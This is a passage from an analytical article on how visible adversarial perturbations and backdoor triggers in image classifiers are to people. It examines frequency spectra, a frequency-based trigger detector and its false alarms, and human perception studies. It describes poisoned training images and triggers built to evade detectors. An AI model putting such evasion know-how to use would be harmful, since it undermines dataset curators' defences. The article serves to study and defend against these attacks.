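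Sen and colleagues' panda experiment provides a counterexample from human viewers. People noticed a standard attack's pattern at about 4 levels, but noticed the change to the whole image only at 9.5 levels. That change brightened dark values and darkened light ones, so on a black-and-white animal it was mostly broad patches, almost certainly coarser than the attack's noise. Yet it had to be more than twice as strong before people saw it, probably because its edges coincided with edges already in the photograph.

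Very gradual changes can be hard to see even without such edges. Suppose a perturbation darkens the left edge of a 299-pixel-wide photograph by 8 levels, brightens the right edge by 8 and varies linearly in between. After rounding, it consists of 17 vertical bands, each one level brighter than the last. In the cosine transform, about 98% of the perturbation's energy is at the lowest frequency above zero. At 60 pixels per degree, that is about 0.1 cycles per degree, far below the range people see best. Someone without the original would probably mistake the gradient for uneven lighting.

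The earlier pattern with one lighter and one darker half also has mostly coarse energy, but the edge down its middle would be easy to see on a plain background. People may therefore overlook a change whose energy is mostly coarse, or they may notice it at once.

### Spectra that follow the model

Adversarial perturbations have no fixed spectrum, so we could not say how visible they are in general even if visibility depended only on frequency. Huang and colleagues described perturbations as mostly high-frequency in 2025, but found that the spectra differed considerably between attacks. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that smoothing universal perturbations made them much less effective, and concluded that they are strictly high-frequency.

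Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, explain much of this variation. Many attacks use the gradient, a list of how quickly the model's error would grow as each pixel value increased. The Fourier transform converts this list into the model's sensitivity to each wave. If U is a transform that preserves lengths, as the Fourier transform does with the right scaling, and X = Ux is the transformed image, then

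gradient with respect to X = U · (gradient with respect to x)

An attack that follows the gradient makes its largest changes where the model is most sensitive, so the perturbation's spectrum tends to resemble the model's sensitivity across frequencies.

Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged this sensitivity over 1,000 images from each dataset. Ordinary ImageNet models responded to a wide range of frequencies, most strongly to those in the middle. Models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 responded most to fine waves, and those trained on house numbers to coarse ones. Training on adversarial examples made models most sensitive to coarse waves on every dataset. The sensitivity also depended on the network's design.

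They then trained models to respond mainly to middle frequencies, and perturbations against those models also had most of their energy there. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models, because the researchers changed the models' sensitivity and the perturbations changed with it.

Defended ImageNet models are most sensitive to coarse waves, so coarse perturbations can still fool them, while ordinary models respond more to middle and fine waves. For the same attack and budget, perturbations made against a defended model will therefore probably be coarser, and people may see them even if they miss those made against an ordinary model.

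### Networks guided by brain recordings

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides another example of training that changes the spectrum. The networks in the study learned to recognise objects while one inner layer also learned to match recordings of human brain activity from seven areas of the visual system. Earlier work had found that matching brain activity made networks harder to fool, especially when the recordings came from later stages of visual processing.

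The researchers attacked seven guided networks and four others with a budget of 4. In all of them, the perturbations had more power in finer waves. But guidance from later areas shifted some of the power to waves that repeat fewer than 3.5 times across the image and to waves that repeat 28 to 56 times. For waves that repeat 56 to 112 times, the perturbations had less power in every guided network than in the unguided one. Results were similar with other budgets and attacks.

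| Cycles per image | Rank correlation between share of power and resistance to attack |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

Shao and colleagues tested whether relying on the right frequencies makes a network robust, as these correlations suggest. Training networks to rely on the range from 28 to 56 made them easier to fool, despite the correlation of 0.98. Training them to rely on coarse waves helped only modestly. The altered spectrum therefore seems to be mostly a by-product of guidance, not the cause of the added robustness.

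The general rise towards fine waves is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shao and colleagues added up the power in each ring around the centre of the spectrum, and outer rings contain more entries. In a 224 × 224 image, about 59% of entries lie between 56 and 112 cycles and 15% between 28 and 56. Noise spread evenly across the spectrum would therefore also produce a rising curve. The differences between networks are more informative because they are measured over the same rings.

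Earlier researchers named the range from 28 to 56 cycles per image the "human channel" because noise there severely disrupts people's ability to recognise objects. But recognising an object through noise is a different task from noticing faint noise. In a 224-pixel-wide image viewed at 60 pixels per degree, this range corresponds to 7.5 to 15 cycles per degree, higher than the frequency to which people are most sensitive. At half the viewing distance, it corresponds to about 3.8 to 7.5 cycles per degree, close to that frequency. Perturbations against guided networks might therefore be slightly easier to see than others of the same strength, but the study did not test this.

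### Putting the wavelet bands in order

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, conclude that perturbations lie mostly in the "high-frequency components of low-frequency bands", rather than in simply coarse or simply fine detail. They split clean and altered images into a coarse band, a, and a fine band, d, and then split every band twice more to get eight. For each band, they computed the cosine similarity between the clean and altered versions and treated low similarity as a sign of strong perturbation. On average across three datasets, four models and two attacks, similarity was lowest in the bands labelled daa and dad.

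The result probably has a simpler explanation. The first split compares neighbouring pixels. In one-pixel-wide stripes that alternate between +8 and −8, every pair differs by the same amount, so the fine band contains the same number everywhere. Because this band has no variation, the program puts everything in the coarse part when it splits the band again. If the letters record the splits in order, the finest possible stripes end up in da and then in daa.

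Zhang, Zeng and colleagues read the letters in the opposite order, but their averages fit the order used here better. Band d has a similarity of 0.783, which lies between da (0.676) and dd (0.823), as expected if those are its two parts. In the paper's order, its parts would be ad (0.927) and dd, which both have a higher similarity than band d itself. The other bands fit the same pattern.

With the bands in order from coarse to fine, similarity falls at every step:

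| Band | Average similarity | Estimated energy of the perturbation compared with the image |
|---|---|---|
| aaa | 0.9996 | 0.1% |
| aad | 0.971 | 6% |
| add | 0.939 | 14% |
| ada | 0.899 | 24% |
| dda | 0.851 | 38% |
| ddd | 0.770 | 69% |
| dad | 0.692 | 109% |
| daa | 0.647 | 139% |

The similarities in the last column are 1/√(1 + r), where r is the perturbation's energy divided by the image's in each band. This formula holds if the perturbation is unrelated to the image's pattern in that band. In the two finest bands, the perturbation has more energy than the image, but photographs have very little energy there. Evenly spread noise would also make similarity fall steadily toward the finer bands, so these similarities do not show that the perturbation's energy is concentrated in any band.

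### Faint stripes and a bright dot

The inference that a mark in the spectrum must be visible fails for a different reason. A spectrum combines evidence from the whole picture, while a viewer has to notice something at a particular place. The earlier example of faint stripes in a grainy 256 × 256 image illustrates this, and a single bright pixel in the same image gives the opposite result:

| Change | Strength compared with the grain at one pixel | Strength compared with the grain in the spectrum |
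|---|---|---|
| One-pixel-wide stripes of +1 and −1 | one eighth | 32 times |
| A single pixel 200 levels brighter | 25 times | one tenth |

The stripes stand out only in the spectrum. The bright pixel can't be distinguished from the grain in the spectrum, but a viewer would probably notice it against a plain background.

Software's advantage with regular patterns grows with the size of the image. Doubling the width and height multiplies the stripes' peak in the spectrum by four but the grain's contribution only by two. The peak therefore doubles relative to the grain, although the stripes are no stronger at any given place in the picture. Zeng and colleagues likewise found that backdoor triggers were easier to separate from clean data in images more than 160 pixels wide.

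### A detector for triggers

Zeng and colleagues (2021) found strong fine components in the average spectra of images with triggers and used them to build a detector. They trained a neural network on the cosine transforms of clean images and of copies with generic alterations, such as random rectangles, noise, shadows or a faint second picture. The training set contained none of the triggers used in the test. Across three image collections, the detector identified an average of 98.5% of the images with triggers.

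For comparison, they also trained a detector on the pixels themselves. Half of the test images were clean, so the reported accuracy also reveals the false-alarm rate:

false-alarm rate = 1 + detection rate − 2 × accuracy

On CIFAR-10, this gives about 2.3% for the frequency-based detector and 1.8% for the pixel-based one. These two rates are close enough that we can compare the detection rates directly.

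| Trigger | Detected from frequencies | Detected from pixels |
|---|---|---|
| White square | 90.50% | 1.38% |
| Blended second picture | 96.30% | 30.90% |
| Faint pattern with a 2-norm limit | 99.99% | 56.46% |
| Hidden pattern with a 0-norm limit | 100% | 0% |

Neither detector's results matched how visible the perturbations were. The frequency-based detector found the faint pattern more often than the plainly visible white square, and the pixel-based detector missed almost every square.

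The gap between the detectors shows that, with these training examples, the network learned to recognise unfamiliar triggers much more easily from frequencies than from pixels. The faint pattern is also present in the pixels, which contain the same information as the transform. A different network or training set might have narrowed the gap.

### False alarms on unfamiliar pictures

A detector of this kind has to learn what clean images normally look like, which differs between collections. Zeng and colleagues took the detector trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of German traffic signs. It still detected 99.95% of the images with the faint pattern, but its accuracy was only 68.40%, which by the formula above means it also flagged about 63% of the clean images.

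| Detector tested on German traffic signs | Detection rate, faint pattern | Accuracy | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on CIFAR-10 | 99.95% | 68.40% | 63% |
| The same, tuned with 100 clean traffic-sign images | 99.97% | 91.45% | 17% |
| Trained on traffic signs | 100% | 93.96% | 12% |

To tune the detector, the researchers added an altered copy of each of the 100 clean images. This removed most of the false alarms, but detection of the blended picture fell from 96% to 46%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the large difference between the two collections. It did not occur when they tuned the detector for Chinese traffic signs.

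False alarms matter even more in practice, because a real training set is unlikely to be half poisoned. In Turner and colleagues' experiment, 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned. With a false-alarm rate of 63%, a detector would flag about 31,500 clean images along with the 100 poisoned ones. Even at 2.3%, it would flag about 1,150 clean images, so fewer than one in ten of the flagged images would be poisoned. A curator would still have far fewer images to check, but a flag alone would be weak evidence that a particular image was poisoned.

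The detector works without the original image, so it is useful to a curator who has only the altered copy. Computing the spectrum of a difference requires both images, and anyone who has both can subtract one from the other and find every altered pixel, however faint the change. Some papers nevertheless call a trigger "visible in the frequency domain" because it shows up in a plot of that spectrum. The plot shows how the change is distributed across frequencies, but any change will appear in it with enough amplification.

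### Visible or not, flagged or not

Zeng and colleagues did not test whether people could see any of the triggers, so their detection rates are not evidence about visibility. They also designed a smooth trigger, without fine components, that the detector could not find even after extra training on another smoothed pattern. Training on the smooth trigger itself raised accuracy to 82.49%. Gao, Chen and colleagues say in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* that the smooth trigger leaves visible artifacts. If so, a person can notice it more easily than the original detector can.

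Later attackers designed triggers to be faint in both the picture and its spectrum. Gao and colleagues tested one in 2024 and report that Zeng and colleagues' detector flagged 49.96% of the images containing it, compared with 91.72% of those with a visible square. If the false-alarm rate was still about 2%, flagging half of the altered images would mean a d′ of about 2, which is far better than guessing, although Gao and colleagues regard the result as effective evasion.

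The evidence that people cannot see this trigger is also incomplete, because Gao and colleagues relied on their own inspection and automatic scores. The average PSNR was between 36 and 38 dB on four image collections, which corresponds to typical changes of about 3 to 4 levels. In Redgrave and Czajka's study of bird photographs, people identified most of the images altered with a budget of 4. The perturbations and pictures in the two studies were different, but the comparison shows that changes of this size can be visible.

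The table combines these results. "Flagged" means detected by Zeng and colleagues' frequency-based detector. The visibility labels are researchers' own judgements, since none of these triggers was tested with viewers.

| | Flagged | Often or always missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Judged visible** | White square on CIFAR-10 (90.50% detected) | Smooth trigger, before the detector trained on it |
| **Judged invisible** | Faint pattern with a 2-norm limit on CIFAR-10 (99.99% detected) | Trigger designed to be faint in both domains (49.96% detected) |

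## Can a score in either domain predict what people see?

Researchers can test whether pixel or frequency scores predict visibility only by comparing them with human judgements of the same attacks. For this comparison, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, ran 20 attacks, in 23 settings, on six image collections. They scored the results with 24 measures and collected 30,369 human judgements from 1,526 completed questionnaires.

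Twelve of the 23 settings spread faint noise over the whole image, and five add a small patch. The other six change the whole image in another way, for instance by tinting or warping it.

### Three kinds of observer

Liu and colleagues wrote a 20-item questionnaire for each of three roles a person checking a dataset might have. Participants in the role of the dataset's owner, who has the original images, saw a clean image beside a second image and said whether the two looked identical. A tenth of the pairs were identical. Participants in the role of someone who knows the dataset but lacks the originals saw three clean images from the same collection, then judged 20 others as benign or suspicious. Participants in the role of a newcomer judged 20 images with nothing to compare them with.

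The last column of the table gives the sensitivity, d′, that the two rates imply.

| What observers could compare with | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.23% | 2.3 |
| Other clean images from the dataset | 62.2% | 12.46% | 1.5 |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.70% | 1.2 |

Observers with no reference flagged more altered images than those who had seen clean examples. Liu and colleagues had expected the opposite, and they conclude that their results refute the idea that people who don't know the dataset are more likely to miss adversarial images. But the observers with no reference also flagged almost twice as many clean images. They were more inclined to flag any image and slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones. With the same sensitivity (d′) but a false-alarm rate of 12.46%, they would have detected only about 51% of the altered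 images.

These sensitivities are rough because they pool attacks that people nearly always noticed with attacks they mostly missed, which tends to understate sensitivity. For example, with 5% false alarms, an attack that people detect 99% of the time has a d′ of 4.0, and one they detect half the time has a d′ of 1.6. The average is 2.8, but pooling the two attacks gives a detection rate of 74.5% and a d′ of only 2.3.

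The d′ of 2.3 for observers who had the original also comes from a formula for single images, although these observers compared pairs. Under a common model of same/different tasks, the same two rates give a d′ of about 3.7. The drop from 1.5 to 1.2 is easier to interpret because both groups answered the same question about single images.

The false-alarm rate also depended on the image collection. MNIST-M places handwritten digits over patches of photographs, so even its clean images look odd. Observers flagged 30.3% of these clean images after seeing examples and 48.8% without them. For ImageNet photographs, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5.5% in all three experiments. People already know what an ordinary photograph looks like, so examples probably help most with unfamiliar kinds of images.

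### How well the scores ranked the attacks

Liu and colleagues ranked the attacks by each score and by detection rate, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relation. PSNR and SSIM have negative correlations because higher values mean that two images are closer. The frequency distance is a 1-norm, the sum of the absolute differences in the frequency domain.

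| Score | With the original | With other clean images | With no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| ∞-norm | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Frequency distance | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Focal frequency loss | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

When viewers had the original, several scores ranked the attacks well. The paper also reports Kendall's correlation, which reflects how often a score and the viewers put two attacks in the same order of noticeability. Chance would give a match on 50% of pairs, ignoring ties. PSNR matched the viewers' order on about 84% of pairs when they had the original and 70% when they did not. The frequency distance matched it on about 75% and 62%, respectively.

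The spectral angle mapper matched PSNR's 0.82 for observers who had the original image. It comes from the analysis of aerial landscape images and compares the mix of colours at each pixel, not spatial frequencies as its name might suggest. Multiplying all three colour values of a pixel by the same factor does not change the score.

These correlations are high partly because the attacks differ so much in strength. The mean squared error ranged from 3.7 for Carlini and Wagner's attack to 4,225 for a photo filter. Most measures of change would rank such extremes the same way as a person comparing the images side by side, but attacks of similar strength are harder to rank.

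A good ranking also doesn't provide a threshold for visibility. Nine of the noise attacks target finished models, and eight of these had an average LPIPS below 0.01, the threshold that Kalmykov and colleagues used. Yet observers who had the original for comparison detected an average of 62% of the images from the nine attacks. The average for the eight was at least 57%, even if observers detected every image from the ninth.

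LPIPS values also vary widely between studies at the same budget. At 8/255, the attacks in *Hide and Seek* averaged between 0.005 and 0.011, while *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* reports 0.067 and *RAID* reports 0.09. Image size, the attack and the version of LPIPS may all contribute, so a threshold from one study may not work in another.

None of the 23 settings produced perturbations that were invisible beside the original image. People noticed Carlini and Wagner's attack least, but they still called its images different from the originals in 23.3% of pairs, compared with 5.23% of identical pairs.

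### Noise attacks on their own

Most scores correlated better with people's judgments when Liu and colleagues compared only attacks that spread noise over the whole image. They report these correlations for observers who were not shown the original image.

| Score, noise attacks only | With other clean images | With no reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| ∞-norm | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| PSNR | −0.80 | −0.75 |
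| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Frequency distance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Focal frequency loss | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The ∞-norm was useless for ranking six of the twelve attacks because they share a budget of 8, which makes their largest changes practically equal. It is also misleading for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which had a slightly larger maximum change than those six but made the smallest overall change of all 23 settings.

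The frequency distance improved most, from 0.35 to 0.81 and from 0.29 to 0.79. Across all attacks, it had greatly underrated patches. It gave a 4 × 4 black-and-white square 14.0 and FGSM's noise 46.3, even though the square had more than five times the squared error and viewers noticed patch attacks far more often than noise attacks.

Without the patches and filters, the frequency distance behaves much like the 2-norm. It is between 5.8 and 6.0 times the root-mean-square pixel change for five of the attacks with a budget of 8, but only about 0.8 times that change for the square.

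That low score is surprising because an ordinary two-dimensional Fourier transform spreads such a small square over nearly all frequencies. Given the squared errors in the paper, the square's frequency distance should be larger than FGSM's. The weak correlations across all attacks may therefore be partly due to how Liu and colleagues computed this score, and other frequency distances might correlate more strongly.

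### Why focal frequency loss follows squared error

Focal frequency loss did about as well as the 2-norm when observers had the original, probably because the two scores are closely related. By Parseval's theorem, the loss that Jiang and colleagues defined is the mean squared error with a weight between 0 and 1 on each frequency. The result therefore need not mean that frequency analysis captures something about visibility.

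The averages that Liu and colleagues report show how little the weights matter for ranking attacks:

| Attack | Mean squared error | Focal frequency loss | Loss divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 3.7 | 2.2 | 0.61 |
| Fixed faint pattern | 24.5 | 24.2 | 0.99 |
| FGSM | 59.2 | 35.3 | 0.60 |
| 4 × 4 square | 333 | 283 | 0.85 |
| Photo filter | 4,225 | 3,195 | 0.76 |

Across all 23 settings, the loss was between about 0.5 and 1 times the mean squared error, while the error itself varied by a factor of more than 1,000. The weights therefore rarely change the ranking of attacks unless their errors are similar. The loss and the squared error also correlate nearly equally with detection, at 0.78 and 0.79 when people can see the original image and 0.39 and 0.42 when they can't.

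The ratio carries some information about frequency, but that information did not help predict what people noticed. The ratio is close to 1 for the fixed pattern, which suggests that most of the pattern's energy lies at a few frequencies of similar strength. It is about 0.6 for noise that spreads over many frequencies.

### A photo filter with and without the original

One of the attacks uses an Instagram filter called Nashville as its trigger. The filtered images had a PSNR of 12.6 dB, the largest difference from the originals of any attack by that measure, which corresponds to a typical change of about 60 levels. Observers who had the original for comparison noticed the difference in 98.6% of pairs, but those who didn't flagged only 33% to 39% of the filtered images. Calculated with the average false-alarm rates, the second group's d′ was between 0.3 and 0.9.

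People are used to filtered photographs, so a filter gives them little reason for suspicion unless they can see the original. The pattern is the same but weaker for the six attacks that change the whole picture, where detection averaged 72.9% beside the original and about 50% without it. Patches were obvious either way, with detection at 92.7% with the original and 89.0% with other clean images.

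All 24 scores compare the altered image with its original and give one number for the pair. That number cannot match both the filter's 98.6% and its 33% to 39%, which helps explain why the correlations fell when observers lacked the original. Predicting what those observers will notice may require a score calculated from the altered image alone, as NIQE is, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

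Other colour changes may be less convincing than a filter designed to look good. Fazlija and colleagues tested an attack, also included by Liu and colleagues, that shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture. Its images scored almost two points lower than real ones in the ratings, though fooling a defended model may have required stronger shifts than usual.

### Image content, enlargement and participants

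The numerical scores showed very similar patterns on all six image collections, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the choice of collection had little effect on them. Viewers, however, found noise harder to notice in the detailed photographs of ImageNet, while most attacks stood out in computer-generated digits on clean backgrounds. This fits the evidence that texture hides faint patterns.

Small patches were also less noticeable in larger images. A 4 × 4 square covers about 1.6% of a 32 × 32 image but only 0.03% of a 224 × 224 one. ImageNet images differ from those in the other collections in both size and content, so the study cannot separate the two effects.

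The questionnaires also displayed the collections differently. Liu and colleagues shrank ImageNet photographs to 200 × 200 pixels and enlarged the smaller images fourfold. Shrinking averages away some fine noise, while a fourfold enlargement brings it closer to the spatial frequencies that people see best. The detection rates for small images therefore apply to viewers who zoom in. Zooming in is realistic for a curator, because a 32-pixel-wide picture is tiny on a modern screen. However, a score computed from the original files doesn't account for enlargement.

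The participants were senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions, and some of them knew about machine learning or attacks on it. They took a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs, about 4.6 seconds each, and 66 seconds for 20 single images with examples, about 3.3 seconds each. People who looked longer might find more, and members of the public might find less.

Liu and colleagues had first tried Mechanical Turk, paying $0.50 for each of 200 questionnaires. As checks, each questionnaire included two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different ones. Workers said about half the pairs of each kind were different, so their answers were practically random, and the researchers abandoned the attempt. Without the checks, they could have concluded that people cannot see any of the attacks.

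Liu and colleagues concluded from the student results that noise with a budget of 8, or an average change of 5 to 8 levels per value, is too strong to go unnoticed. Redgrave and Czajka reached a similar conclusion about a budget of 8 using their bird photographs. They add that smaller budgets pose a greater risk where people monitor a system, because an operator who can see the perturbation can at least identify why the model failed.

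### Warped traffic signs

Bending an image slightly can change many pixel values without adding visible noise. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, use such a warp as a trigger and call it imperceptible. They mixed altered and original versions of 25 traffic signs and asked 40 people, who had first learned how the attack works, whether each image was genuine. They repeated the test with four older triggers and reported how often people answered wrongly, from which we can compute d′.

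| Trigger | Altered signs detected | Clean signs flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| Blended second picture | 98.6% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Faint stripes | 97.3% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Artificial reflection | 97.7% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| Warping | 61.4% | 17.4% | 1.2 |

Warping was clearly the hardest trigger to spot, but it was not imperceptible. Participants missed 38.6% of the warped signs, which Nguyen and Tran describe as not far from the 50% expected from guessing. However, participants flagged warped signs three and a half times as often as clean ones, and if they had been guessing, they would have flagged both equally often.

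Liu and colleagues' observers had more trouble with the same attack. They detected it 28.5% of the time when they saw the image beside the original, 17.8% when they saw it with other clean images, and 32.6% when they had no reference. Combined with the average false-alarm rates, these figures give a d′ of about 1.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so people could barely tell the warped images from clean ones without the original.

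Three differences probably helped Nguyen and Tran's participants. They knew to look for bent shapes, and traffic signs have familiar outlines. In the two warped signs that participants spotted most often, a circle was not quite round and a straight edge curved slightly. Participants also saw both versions of each sign, so they could compare them from memory. A curator who suspects this particular attack would probably do better than one looking for anything odd.

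Squared error also fails to predict how visible warping is. In Liu and colleagues' study, warping had an average squared error of 45.9, slightly above the average of about 40 for the nine noise attacks on finished models. But when the images were shown beside the originals, people noticed warping in 28.5% of pairs and the noise in 62.0%. SSIM, which is higher for more similar images, was closer to the human result, at 0.983 for warping and about 0.96 for the noise.

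SSIM, like LPIPS, penalises small shifts that people easily overlook. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, a harmless two-pixel crop scored worse on SSIM than noise with a perturbation budget of 8.

### Tests since 2022

A later study by Fazlija and colleagues tested whether scores can predict which images from a single attack look most altered. This is harder than ranking different attacks, because the images vary less. They compared 15 scores with people's average rating of each altered image. The best predictors included TOPIQ and PieAPP, which use neural networks to compare an image with its original.

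| Attack | Average ratings per altered image | Best score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 8.8 | TOPIQ | 0.46 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | TOPIQ | 0.27 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP | 0.17 |
| NCF | 1.7 | PSNR | 0.15 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ | 0.14 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ | 0.10 |

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that no existing score reliably tracks human judgement. Noisy ratings may be part of the problem, because even a perfect score could not correlate strongly with an average of two people's opinions of how altered an image looks. But noise does not explain the result for AdvPP, whose images had the most ratings and the weakest correlation. Accurate predictions would have been most useful for AdvPP, because its images were the hardest to tell from real ones.

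*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) reports a human test of poisoned training images made with an image generator. The test follows Nguyen and Tran's approach but uses a forced choice. The researchers briefed twenty participants on typical triggers, then asked them to pick the poisoned image from groups of five, using 200 groups from each of three collections. Participants chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, almost exactly the 80% expected from guessing.

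If every participant judged every group, the test produced 12,000 answers. If those answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the share of correct choices would be about 19.1% to 20.5%. Even at the upper end, people would have seen the trigger, rather than guessed correctly, in fewer than 1% of groups. Answers from the same person or about the same group are not fully independent, but this is still much stronger evidence than a near-chance result from 30 trials.

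The result applies to people who don't have the original image. It also depends on participants making an effort through all 600 groups, because careless answers would produce the same 80%. The paper does not mention including any groups with an obvious trigger, which would have shown whether participants were paying attention.
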